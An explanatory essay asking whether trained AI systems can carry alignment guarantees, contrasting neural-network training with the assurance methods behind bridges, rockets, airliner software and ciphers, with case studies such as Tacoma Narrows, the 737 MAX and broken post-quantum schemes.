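# Can AI systems that are trained rather than designed carry alignment guarantees?

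## What is the difference between designing a system and training one?

Engineers choose the parts of a designed system, and how those parts fit together, for stated reasons. Bridges, jet engines and most computer programs are designed systems. A trained system's behaviour comes from numerical weights set by an optimisation procedure rather than by a person. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained systems, as are most programs that recognise faces or translate text. The distinction matters for AI safety because engineers usually support a guarantee about a machine by explaining how they designed it. A large part of that explanation is missing for a trained system, and researchers disagree about whether anything else can replace it.

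Developers train a system when writing the program by hand would take too long, or when nobody knows how to write it. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years and throwing nothing away, might write the program for a machine able to pass for a person in conversation. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a simple "child" program and then educating it. Not knowing how to write the program has turned out to matter more than the time it would take. Chris Olah, who has led research on the insides of neural networks at several AI companies, pointed out in a 2021 interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that nobody could directly write a program to classify images, though people could train a network to do it.

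### What developers choose and what they leave to training

Here is a hand-written program that controls a boiler:

```
if temperature < 18: heating = on
if temperature > 20: heating = off
```

Somebody picked 18 because the people in the building find anything lower too cold. The gap between 18 and 20 keeps the boiler from switching on and off every few minutes, as it would with a single threshold. Anyone who doubts the program can ask about either line and get an answer. Much larger programs can be explained in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that its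 engineers could have explained the meaning of every number in it.

A neural network has no such lines. It turns its input, such as a piece of text, into numbers and combines them with other numbers, called weights or parameters, in many successive layers to produce an output. A large language model has billions or even trillions of weights, and researchers don't know how to pick good values for them in advance, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains.

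Developers choose the network's architecture, which specifies its operations, their order and the number of weights. They choose the training data and an objective, a formula that scores the network's output. For a language model, the first objective is to predict the next word of a passage. They also choose the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights to improve the score. The weights start out random, and their final values come from the optimiser's adjustments. OpenAI describes this division in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025): "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

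Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer runs. Two comparisons between this process and training disagree about whether training has anything like source code. In his essay *Software 2.0*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that neural networks are a new kind of software whose code no human writes. In his comparison, the dataset and the architecture serve as the source code, and training compiles them into the finished network. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) described ordinary software as going from a design document to source code to a binary, whereas training goes from a goal to a binary with nothing like source code in between.

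Olah's version seems better for questions about guarantees. A compiler is supposed to preserve the meaning of each instruction, so a programmer who has checked the source knows a good deal about the binary. A dataset mostly supplies examples. Someone who had read all of it still would not know what rule the network will follow on an input outside it.

Developers cannot always explain even the design choices they make themselves. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the paper that introduced SwiGLU, an improvement to language model architecture. Its author offered no explanation of why SwiGLU worked and credited its success, "as all else, to divine benevolence".

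### One step of gradient descent

The usual optimiser is some version of gradient descent, and a network with a single weight, w, is enough to show how it works. Given an input x, this network outputs wx. The training data consist of one example, in which x = 1 and the right answer is y = 2. The objective is to make the squared error, or loss, as small as possible:

loss = (wx − y)²

Start with w = 0. The network outputs 0 and the loss is 4. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. Calculus gives it as 2x(wx − y), which here comes to −4, and the minus sign means that raising w will lower the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction opposite to the gradient, by an amount that depends on a step size the developer sets. With a step size of 0.1:

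new w = 0 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.4

The loss drops to 2.56. The next step takes w to 0.72, and each later step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 2. After twenty steps, w is about 1.98. The equation w × 1 = 2 has only one solution, so we can know where training will end up without running it. In a case this small, a designer could find the same answer faster on paper.

The result of training becomes harder to predict when the network has a second weight. Suppose the network takes two inputs and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and is again trained on one example, where both inputs are 1 and the answer is 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 now fits the data perfectly. If training starts from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 1). If it starts from (3, 0), it ends at (2.5, −0.5). The data doesn't favour either network, because they give identical outputs whenever the two inputs are equal, as they always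 are in training. But if the first input stays at 1 and the second is set to 0, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 2.5.

This difficulty is far greater in a large language model, which has billions of weights. Its layers feed into one another, so the effect of one weight depends on the values of the others, and no one knows how to solve an equation for the end point of training. In practice, developers find out where training leads by running it. Turing anticipated this too. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and thought that a very large number of solutions would probably do.

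The outcome of training varies less than the number of possible solutions might suggest. Olah reported in the 2021 interview that the same internal parts form repeatedly, even in networks with different architectures and training data. He said in 2024 that every vision model he and his colleagues examined contained units that respond to curves, and biologists later found another of the networks' detectors in rodents. He called his explanation for this speculative, and similarities among networks are far from enough to predict what a particular one will do.

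### Access without understanding

Developers can inspect every number inside a neural network they hold, so the common term "black box" is misleading if it suggests that nobody can look inside. They can print out every weight, record the activations (the numbers that each part of the network produces while it handles a prompt), and change any of these numbers to see what happens. Quanta Magazine compared this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, which neuroscientists don't have. But these readings don't explain the model's behavior, and they are of little use for predicting how it will respond to a new prompt.

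Anyone who reads "w = 2" in the one-weight network knows that the network doubles its input. Reading a large model's weights isn't enough to understand it, partly because the effect of each weight depends on so many others. Researchers have found strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, and then changed the model's knowledge of that concept by editing somewhere else. They have also switched off one component and seen others take over its function.

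The trouble, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, is that a network's weights and arithmetic describe it completely but at too low a level to be useful. Similarly, quantum fields govern every atom in a car's differential, but describing them wouldn't help someone who asks how it lets two wheels turn at different speeds. They also describe a case in which access to a model's internals did help. Language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. A team at Transluce, a research lab, looked at which activations were strong when a small model made this mistake, and found that some were related to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the team suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the work but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

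Researchers can read parts of networks far better now than they could in 2023, but when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the makers of the newest models still did not know exactly how those models think. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK Parliament in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" this problem. Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of models, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false.

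### Where "grown, not crafted" comes from

A popular metaphor for this difference is that trained AIs are grown. "Grown, Not Crafted" is the title of the second chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and the accompanying *Resources for Chapter 2* contrasts modern AIs with "traditional handcrafted software". In discussing the book, Lawfare listed this idea among the core sources of danger in the book's argument.

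The image was in use before that. In 2023 Soares wrote of what happens "when you grow minds" in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, and complained that most AI engineers had given up trying to understand minds and simply trained enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. Among researchers who study the insides of networks, Olah has the best claim to the image. "We don't program, we don't make them, we grow them," he said in November 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He compared the architecture to a scaffold and the objective to the light that the network grows towards. The following spring, Dario Amodei, who founded the AI company Anthropic with Olah and others, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", which he presented as something Olah was fond of saying. The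 Decoder reported that Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, called the technology "more akin to something grown than something made" in a speech. Clark published the speech in *Import AI 431* (2025), a few weeks after the book came out.

People who build these systems and people who want to stop them both use this metaphor, but they draw very different conclusions from it. Olah uses it to suggest studying networks the way biologists study organisms. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, used it in *On AI "Black Boxes"* to argue that regulators should stop expecting perfect explanations. Yudkowsky and Soares see it as a reason not to build superhuman AI at all.

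Calling a trained system "grown" is accurate about who chose what, but rather loose otherwise. A gardener who plants a tomato seed knows from long experience that a tomato plant will come up, while the developer of a new and larger model has much less to go on. But the developer can read and edit every parameter of the model, which no gardener can do with the cells of a plant.

### What would count as a guarantee

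Alignment is the property that an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend, including in situations nobody tested. That last condition makes alignment hard to promise. An exact promise requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. "The heating is off whenever the temperature is above 20" is a specification. "Be helpful" would have to be made more precise to count as one. A guarantee is a justified claim that a system meets its specification over a stated range of conditions, either with certainty or with a bounded chance of failure. Assurance is broader and covers all the evidence and argument that justify relying on a system, which may include a proof.

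The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers every allowed input. Such a proof is easy for the boiler program. No temperature is both below 18 and above 20, so above 20 only the second line applies, and it turns the heating off. The proof covers only the program, not a stuck valve or a thermometer hanging in the sun. Trained weights do not rule out such proofs in principle. With w = 2, one line is enough to prove that the one-weight network gives an output between 0 and 20 for every input between 0 and 10.

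A weaker claim bounds the chance of failure. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 inputs at random from those a system will meet, and the system handles all of them correctly. A system that fails with probability p on each input passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p is more than about 3/n. The tester can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the system fails on fewer than about one input in a thousand. That may be good enough for some uses, but a service that answers a million questions a day could still fail a thousand times daily. The claim also no longer holds under distribution shift, when the situations a system meets in use differ from those in the tests.

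A reasoned case is weaker still. It is an argument that relying on the system is justified, based on mixed evidence such as test results, partial knowledge of the mechanism, limits on where the system may operate and the record of similar systems. It may be very persuasive without yielding a defensible number. By the definition above, it is a guarantee only if it supports certainty or a bound, and otherwise it is assurance.

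Turing thought that machines that learn could not carry the strongest kind of guarantee. "Processes that are learnt do not produce a hundred per cent certainty of result," he wrote, since if they did, the machine could not unlearn them. This is true of a system that keeps learning. But developers commonly fix a network's weights before release, and a network with fixed weights is a definite mathematical function, so there are facts about it to prove. Some researchers still think that training rules out guarantees, for other reasons.

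### Between the two

Few real systems are wholly designed or wholly trained. Developers of trained systems shape behaviour by choosing the data and objectives, and some want much finer control. Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposes using its tools to influence what a model learns from each piece of data, which it calls "intentional design". OpenAI has trained small models with most of their weights forced to zero, hoping to make them easier for people to understand.

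Engineers have always relied on things they did not design, such as the grain of an oak beam. A contributor to the debate around the essay *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* sorted artefacts by whether one can readily explain why they behave as they do. The contributor put bridges, planes and the Linux kernel in the group that one can readily explain, and put trained models in the other group, along with cultivated plant varieties and most pharmaceutical drugs. Doctors prescribe those drugs based on clinical trials and records of side effects, often without a complete account of how they work.

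## Where does the assurance behind bridges, rockets and aircraft come from?

The assurance behind bridges, rockets and aircraft comes partly from theory and partly from measurements, tests and the study of past failures. Engineers use the laws of mechanics to calculate what a bridge can carry, for example, but some engineers rely on tests and other evidence far more than people commonly think. If assurance came only from theory, a trained network would have little hope of a comparable guarantee, because nobody has a theory from which to calculate its behaviour.

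### Calculating whether a bridge will stand

A bridge engineer starts with the loads, which include the bridge's own weight, the traffic and the wind. The engineer uses mechanics to calculate the force these loads put on each beam and cable, then compares that force with the strength of the part. Laboratories measure strength by pulling, bending and crushing samples of steel and concrete until they break.

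A bridge's strength has to exceed its expected load by some margin, because steel varies from batch to batch and nobody knows exactly what traffic the bridge will carry. Engineers traditionally measure this margin by the safety factor, which is the strength divided by the expected load. A beam that can hold 200 tonnes and is expected to carry 100 has a safety factor of 2.

The safety factor leaves out how much the strength and the load vary. Engineers use another measure, the reliability index, to take this into account. Suppose tests on many similar beams give an average strength of 200 tonnes with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread around the average) of 20. Suppose also that the heaviest load in the life of the bridge averages 100 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 15. A beam fails if the load exceeds its strength, so what matters is the difference between the two.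 This difference averages 100 tonnes. If strength and load vary independently, its standard deviation is

√(20² + 15²) = √625 = 25

The reliability index is the average difference divided by its standard deviation, or 100/25 = 4, so the average case is four standard deviations from failure. If both quantities follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the chance of failure is about 3 in 100,000.

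Small changes to the inputs affect this result greatly. If beam strength had a standard deviation of 30 instead of 20, the safety factor would still be 2, but the chance of failure would rise to about 1 in 700. With the original beams, if heavier traffic raised the average load to 120 tonnes, the chance would be about 7 in 10,000.

These inputs come from breaking samples and weighing trucks, not from the laws of mechanics. The bell curve is also an assumption, and it is hard to check because observing failures this rare would take hundreds of thousands of beams. Nowak and Iatsko (2017), in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, note that the probability of failure can be difficult to calculate directly, and that engineers can calculate the index instead. The index is more useful for comparing designs than for forecasting how many bridges will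 collapse.

Most designers never calculate an index. They follow a design code whose writers have already done this work. Under the American code, a designer multiplies each load by a load factor, usually greater than one, and the strength by a resistance factor of one or less. The designer then checks that the reduced strength still exceeds the increased load, and repeats the check for each limit state, which the Federal Highway Administration defines as a condition beyond which a structure no longer meets the relevant design criteria. Limit states can include cracking that lets in water as well as collapse.

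According to Nowak and Iatsko, the code's developers set the load factors so that the factored load was about two standard deviations above the average. They then adjusted the resistance factors until the reliability index came close to a target. They based that target largely on the reliability of bridges designed under the older rules, so the safety required of a new bridge depended partly on past practice. Kulicki (2011), in *The U.S. Experience with Developing and Implementing a Probability Based Limit States*, also credits European engineers who had adopted such methods earlier and whose "history of successful experience" validated the ideas behind the code.

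The measurements can go out of date, which changes the evidence for a particular bridge's safety even though the laws of mechanics stay the same. The code's traffic load was based on the heaviest load expected in 75 years, projected from a survey of about 9,000 trucks in Ontario in 1975. The surveyors mostly picked trucks that looked heavily loaded, which probably made the estimate more cautious. But trucks have since become heavier and more numerous, and the National Cooperative Highway Research Program concluded that the Ontario data no longer represented American traffic. It developed procedures for replacing the data with measurements from sensors that weigh trucks as they drive past.

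### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

On 7 November 1940, the four-month-old Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a fairly light wind. Its deck had often moved up and down before. That morning the motion slowed to 12 cycles a minute and became a twist, tilting the roadway 45 degrees one way and then the other until the deck broke up, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*.

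The designer, Leon Moisseiff, was among the leading suspension bridge engineers of his day, and his design fully met the requirements of accepted theory. He said he was "completely at a loss to explain the collapse". The state transportation department's history, *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, describes a "blind spot" he shared with his colleagues. They used deflection theory to calculate how the cables and deck share the load as both bend. They designed the deck to resist traffic and some sideways wind pressure, but gave almost no thought to whether wind could make it move up and down or twist.

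The usual explanation of the collapse is torsional flutter. A clamp on one of the main cables slipped, which let the deck twist more easily. As the deck twisted, it changed the airflow around it, which twisted it further. Engineers still disagree about some details, but a larger safety factor on the traffic load would not have dealt with the problem, because the force that destroyed the bridge grew with the bridge's own motion.

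Suspension bridges had failed in wind before. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, published a review of more than a century of suspension bridge failures, many of which involved wind. The most recent major failure was in 1889. John Roebling had designed the Brooklyn Bridge, which opened in 1883, to be stable in the wind. Later engineers blamed the early failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship, and their bridges became lighter and more slender. Moisseiff's deck had solid girders only 8 feet deep, 1/350 of the length of the main span.

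Deflection theory made things worse in one respect. Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had earlier proposed a bridge with a stiffening truss 25 feet deep, and leading bridge engineers who have studied his design believe his bridge would still be standing. The theory let Moisseiff justify a far shallower deck, which lacked the stiffness that would have protected the bridge against a danger the theory didn't cover.

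After the collapse, bridge engineers kept deflection theory but added the study of airflow. Researchers at the University of Washington tested models in a wind tunnel, and an advisory board of leading engineers met from 1942 to 1954 to study how to protect bridges from wind, according to ASCE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridges*. Engineers around the world also re-examined existing suspension bridges. Live Science's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapses* reports that the Golden Gate Bridge got extra bracing against twisting after a windstorm threatened it in 1951. The US government now requires a wind tunnel analysis of the preliminary design for any bridge that receives federal funds.

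### Why new rockets fail

Rocket engineers have an excellent theory of how a rocket moves, but new rockets still fail very often. Rockets have to be light, so their structures commonly carry a safety factor of 1.4 or less, which leaves little room for error. A launch also depends on thousands of valves, joints, pumps and lines of code working under extreme conditions for a few minutes.

Rocket developers first look for faults on the ground. They fill tanks with water and raise the pressure, run engines on test stands, and then fire whole stages while clamps hold them down. In January 2026 a first-stage tank for Rocket Lab's new Neutron rocket failed a pressure test, and the company delayed the first flight, as New Space Economy reported. In September 2025 a booster for Firefly's Alpha rocket exploded on the test stand. Firefly traced the explosion to a "process error" during assembly, according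 to Space.com's *12 times rockets and spacecraft crashed and burned in 2025*. Such an error can occur even when the design is sound.

Many faults don't show up until a rocket flies. In March 2025 Spectrum, a new German rocket, fell into the sea about 30 seconds into its first flight. *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, published in response by the space-tracking company Slingshot, reports that 18 of the 40 rockets introduced since 2010 failed on their first flight. Of the 26 that had flown a second time, 7 failed on that flight, and of the 18 that had flown a third time, only 1 did. Part of this improvement may be due to selection, because some companies give up after an early failure. The later samples are also small, and 2 of 13 rockets failed on their fourth flight.

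The record across all rockets, old and new, is much better. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell's *Satellite statistics*, on Jonathan's Space Pages, show that 321 of 329 launch attempts reached orbit in 2025, as did 220 of the first 226 in 2026. The same physics applies to a rocket's first flight and its hundredth, but by the hundredth, engineers have usually found and removed many of the faults.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, needs an estimate of how likely a rocket is to fail to judge the risk to people on the ground. In 2000 the FAA proposed assuming a 31% chance of failure for each of a new rocket's first 15 flights, and 10% for each of the next 15. Its current rules are more flexible, but they still give priority to the flight record. *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance that the FAA opened for comment in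 August 2025, requires developers of rockets that have flown fewer than twice to base the estimate on the flights of similar rockets from similar companies. Developers may also build an estimate from the reliability of individual components, but only if they show that it agrees with the historical record.

The draft explains that the agency is wary of a developer's own figures because developers often aim for a certain reliability, but the real figure is "typically far lower, at least until a system is very mature". One criterion in the guidance counts a developer as experienced if it has produced a single vehicle that fails no more than a third of the time.

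Some companies use flights to find faults. On 13 November 2026 SpaceX's Starship reached orbit on a test flight, but its booster malfunctioned and ended up in the water, according to PBS News' *SpaceX's Starship soars into orbit after booster malfunction thwarts double catch attempt* (2026). According to the FAA draft, developers who work this way generally have more failures in their early flights than those who try to fix weaknesses before launch.

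A few successes are weak evidence that a rocket is reliable. A rocket that fails a third of the time has a 44% chance of succeeding on both of its first two flights. Slingshot counted the first two flights of Vulcan, a rocket built by United Launch Alliance (ULA), as successes. The Space Review reported that a problem in February 2026 grounded it, and on 15 November it failed with 40 Amazon satellites on board. ULA had never lost a payload before, according to *Vulcan Failure Reflects an Industry in Disarray* (Dominik, 2026).

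The rocket flew for about ten minutes, but its booster had performed poorly since just after liftoff (Wall, 2026, *ULA lost a Vulcan Centaur rocket 10 minutes after launch*). Within three days, ULA had narrowed the problem down to an inadequate supply of propellant to the first-stage engines (Wall, 2026, *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'*). It had not yet found the root cause, but it knew which part of the destroyed rocket to investigate.

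### One in a billion

Regulators set a numerical safety target for airliners. The FAA calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under the FAA's guidance in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each kind of catastrophic failure should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The target applies to each kind of failure separately, not to the aircraft as a whole.

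This figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They concluded that such faults should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up the probability of every hazard to check this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share:

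1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The accident rate and the share of accidents due to system faults were rough estimates, and the figure of one hundred was assumed for convenience. The FAA has kept the result because aircraft designed to it have been acceptably safe in service.

No test programme could run long enough to confirm such a figure directly, so manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose a hydraulic pump fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that service records can establish. If the aircraft has a redundant second pump, so that it can fly on either, and the two fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, which is well within the target.

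That multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. A fire could destroy both if they sit side by side, and a mechanic who misassembles one may make the same mistake with the other. The FAA therefore recommends separate studies of equipment that shares a space, of outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and of errors in design or maintenance that could affect every copy of a part.

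The FAA doesn't rely on the calculation alone, either. Designers must assume that any single part can fail during any flight, whatever its calculated reliability, and must ensure that such a failure would not be catastrophic. If experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion does not satisfy the agency.

### Software and DO-178C

This arithmetic doesn't work for software. A program doesn't wear out, and two computers running the same faulty program will make the same mistake at the same moment, so a second copy gives no protection. The aviation industry instead has rules for how people develop software. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011.

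DO-178C has five levels, from A to E, based on the worst effect a software error could have. At level A, an error could be catastrophic. Developers must write down what the program should do, and trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also account for any code that doesn't serve a requirement. Someone other than the programmer must check much of this work.

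Developers also have to measure how thoroughly their tests exercised the code. Suppose a line of code opens a valve if conditions X and Y are both true. At level A, the tests must show that changing either condition alone can change the outcome. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only X true and one with only Y true. DO-333, a supplement to the standard, lets developers replace some tests with mathematical proofs.

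Completing all these steps doesn't yield a failure rate. No theory connects the steps to one error in a billion hours, and confidence in them rests heavily on decades of flights by aircraft whose software went through a similar process. Level A development also assumes that people wrote the code to meet stated requirements, which makes learned components hard to certify.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but a high reading from just one could activate MCAS.

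On 29 October 2018 one sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last minutes of the flight, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight was off by 59 degrees, and 157 people died in the crash. MCAS responded to the false readings as its designers had specified. Testing the code against its requirements would not have caught the error, because the requirements were wrong.

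In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board traced that error to an assumption about pilots. Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate when it shouldn't. It rated this hazard as "major", two steps below catastrophic on the FAA's current scale, because it expected pilots to recognise the problem quickly and correct it. The FAA's current guidance allows a major failure to be up to ten thousand times more probable than a catastrophic one. A catastrophic rating would also have brought in the rule against single failures, making it very hard to justify a function that one bad sensor could trigger.

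Boeing did test its assumption about how pilots would respond, by putting them in a simulator and moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it. But it never simulated the failed sensor that could cause the movement, so the pilots didn't face the other effects of a false reading. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the crews got alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Robert Sumwalt, the chairman of the NTSB, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the regulator expected.

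A different crew had encountered the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely. Boeing's assumption therefore held for some pilots, which may have made it harder to recognise as a weak point in the safety case.

The FAA (2021) issued an emergency directive after the first crash and grounded the aircraft after the second, then listed design issues for Boeing to address. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors before it acts. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to demand clearer documentation of how systems can fail and how quickly pilots are likely to respond, and the 2024 guidance includes this.

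As with the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, engineers had followed the accepted method and left something out of the model. The bridge designers had overlooked a way the bridge could fail, while Boeing had identified the right hazard but misjudged how people would respond to it.

### What engineers get from design

Engineers can analyze a designed system part by part. A hydraulic pump has a known job and known connections to the rest of the aircraft, so engineers can test it on a bench, learn from its record in other aircraft and combine its failure rate with that of a backup. To combine the rates, they need theory, or at least a sound understanding of how the parts affect one another, because thousands of hours of pump tests would not show how likely a fire is to destroy both pumps at once.

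Engineers learned much of what they know about how things fail from actual failures. Mechanics is enough to predict that an overloaded beam will break, but bridge designers learned from nineteenth-century collapses that wind can destroy a bridge, forgot it, and learned it again from the collapse at Tacoma. Theory later explained flutter well enough for engineers to prevent it in new bridges, which a list of collapses could not have done. Learning from failure before having a theory is only acceptable when each failure is visible and limited, so that engineers can still stiffen the other bridges or ground the other aircraft.

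Engineers use theory to decide where to put a margin and how to combine separate uncertainties, and they base its size on measured variation and on what has worked before. Margins are the best protection they have against dangers that nobody has listed. The FAA's 2024 guidance describes them as an allowance for "any undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". Eldridge's deeper truss would have provided such a margin at Tacoma, although nobody at the time knew exactly what danger it would guard against.

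Before engineers can find and fix a cause, something has to fail, and they need drawings, records and sensor readings to trace the failure to a particular part or assumption. ULA could connect Vulcan's weak thrust to its propellant supply because engineers knew what each part of the booster was supposed to do. People investigating a trained network can take any number of readings, but they have no account of what each part is supposed to do.

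## Where does confidence in a cipher come from?

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Designers choose every step of a modern cipher and publish the result, yet nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use are secure. People trust them because of partial proofs and because many skilled attackers have tried and failed to break them.

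### A complete specification without a complete proof

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects a large share of the world's internet traffic and stored data. NIST, the US standards agency, adopted it in 2001. One version, AES-128, uses a 128-bit key to encrypt a 128-bit block in ten rounds of nearly identical operations. A programmer can implement it in a few hundred lines of code.

An attacker can always try every key, but there are 2¹²⁸ of them, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years. AES is secure if no method of attack is much faster than this. This claim covers every possible method, including those nobody has invented, and mathematicians have few tools for proving such claims. Proving that a family of ciphers with keys of any length has no efficient attack would also prove that P differs from NP, one of the most famous open problems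 in mathematics.

The one-time pad is an exception. It combines each bit of the message with a fresh random bit of key, and the mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the result reveals nothing about the message except its length. But each message needs a new key as long as the message itself, so the one-time pad is impractical for most purposes.

### Ruling out known attacks

Designers can prove that particular kinds of attack will fail. One such attack is differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for a difference between the outputs that appears more often than chance would produce. That difference can reveal part of the key.

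Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed AES, chose its parts to limit these patterns. AES treats a block as 16 bytes of eight bits each. In each round it replaces every byte using a fixed table, the S-box, and then mixes the bytes in groups of four. If the input to an S-box changes in a given way, even the likeliest change in its output has a probability of only 1 in 64, or 2⁻⁶. The mixing step spreads changes around. If any byte in a group changes, then at least five of the eight bytes going in and coming out must change. Daemen and Rijmen proved that, as a result, any pattern that runs through four rounds involves at least 5 × 5 = 25 S-boxes with changed inputs. If these behave independently, the probability of the whole pattern is at most

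(2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰

A block has only 2¹²⁸ possible values, so an attacker who encrypted all of them would not expect to see the pattern even once. The other six rounds are a safety margin, like the extra depth in Eldridge's bridge deck.

Treating the S-boxes as independent is an approximation, and the bound doesn't cover every kind of attack. Researchers have broken seven of the ten rounds with a meet-in-the-middle attack, which saves time by building an enormous table in advance. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that one of the company's models, Claude Mythos Preview, had made the best such attack 200 to 800 times faster. "Broken" here means only that the attack is faster than trying every key. The attacker would still need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which nobody could collect, and the attack doesn't work on the full ten rounds.

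### What a reduction proves

Public-key schemes let strangers communicate without first sharing a secret key. Many come with a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve some stated mathematical problem.

Michael Rabin published an early example in 1979. The owner of the key picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product, N. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by N and sends the remainder. To read the message, an attacker has to find a number whose square leaves that remainder.

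Suppose somebody builds a machine that can do this. Here is how to use it to factor N, taking N = 77:

1. Pick a number, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.
2. Give 23 to the machine. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The machine has no way to tell which one you picked.
3. If it returns 45, subtract 10 to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, which is a factor of 77. An answer of 32 gives the other factor, 11.
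4. If it returns 10 or 67, start again with a different number.

Each attempt has an even chance of working, so the chance that twenty attempts all fail is about one in a million. Breaking Rabin's scheme is therefore at least as hard as factoring N.

The reduction doesn't prove that factoring is hard. Nobody has proved that, and factoring keeps getting easier. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in September 2026. It took ten days and the equivalent of about 30 years on a single graphics chip, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Two months later, AI agents at Google DeepMind found more efficient ways to attack 1024-bit keys, although *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) noted that keys of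 2048 bits or more remained secure.

The security a reduction proves also depends on what it assumes the attacker can do. Rabin's proof covers an attacker who sees only N and encrypted messages. If attackers can persuade the owner to decrypt numbers of their choice, they can use the owner as the machine in step 2 and follow the proof's own method to factor N, which breaks the scheme.

### SIKE and HAWK

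Since proofs leave so many questions unanswered, cryptographers rely heavily on public attempts to break a scheme. A large quantum computer could factor big numbers efficiently, so NIST has been choosing "post-quantum" replacements that should resist one. It publishes the candidates and invites anyone to attack them.

One candidate, SIKE, survived this for more than four years. In July 2022, a few weeks after NIST had advanced it to the fourth round, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke it completely with an attack that took about an hour on an ordinary computer. SIKE relied on the difficulty of finding a certain kind of map between two elliptic curves, but its public keys also contained extra information about the map. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to exploit that information, which let them break SIKE without solving the general problem of finding such maps.

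HAWK, a digital signature scheme, failed less completely in July 2026. Digital signatures let people check that a message is authentic. HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years. According to Anthropic, Mythos found and verified a much better attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. The researcher who worked with it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on managing the project.

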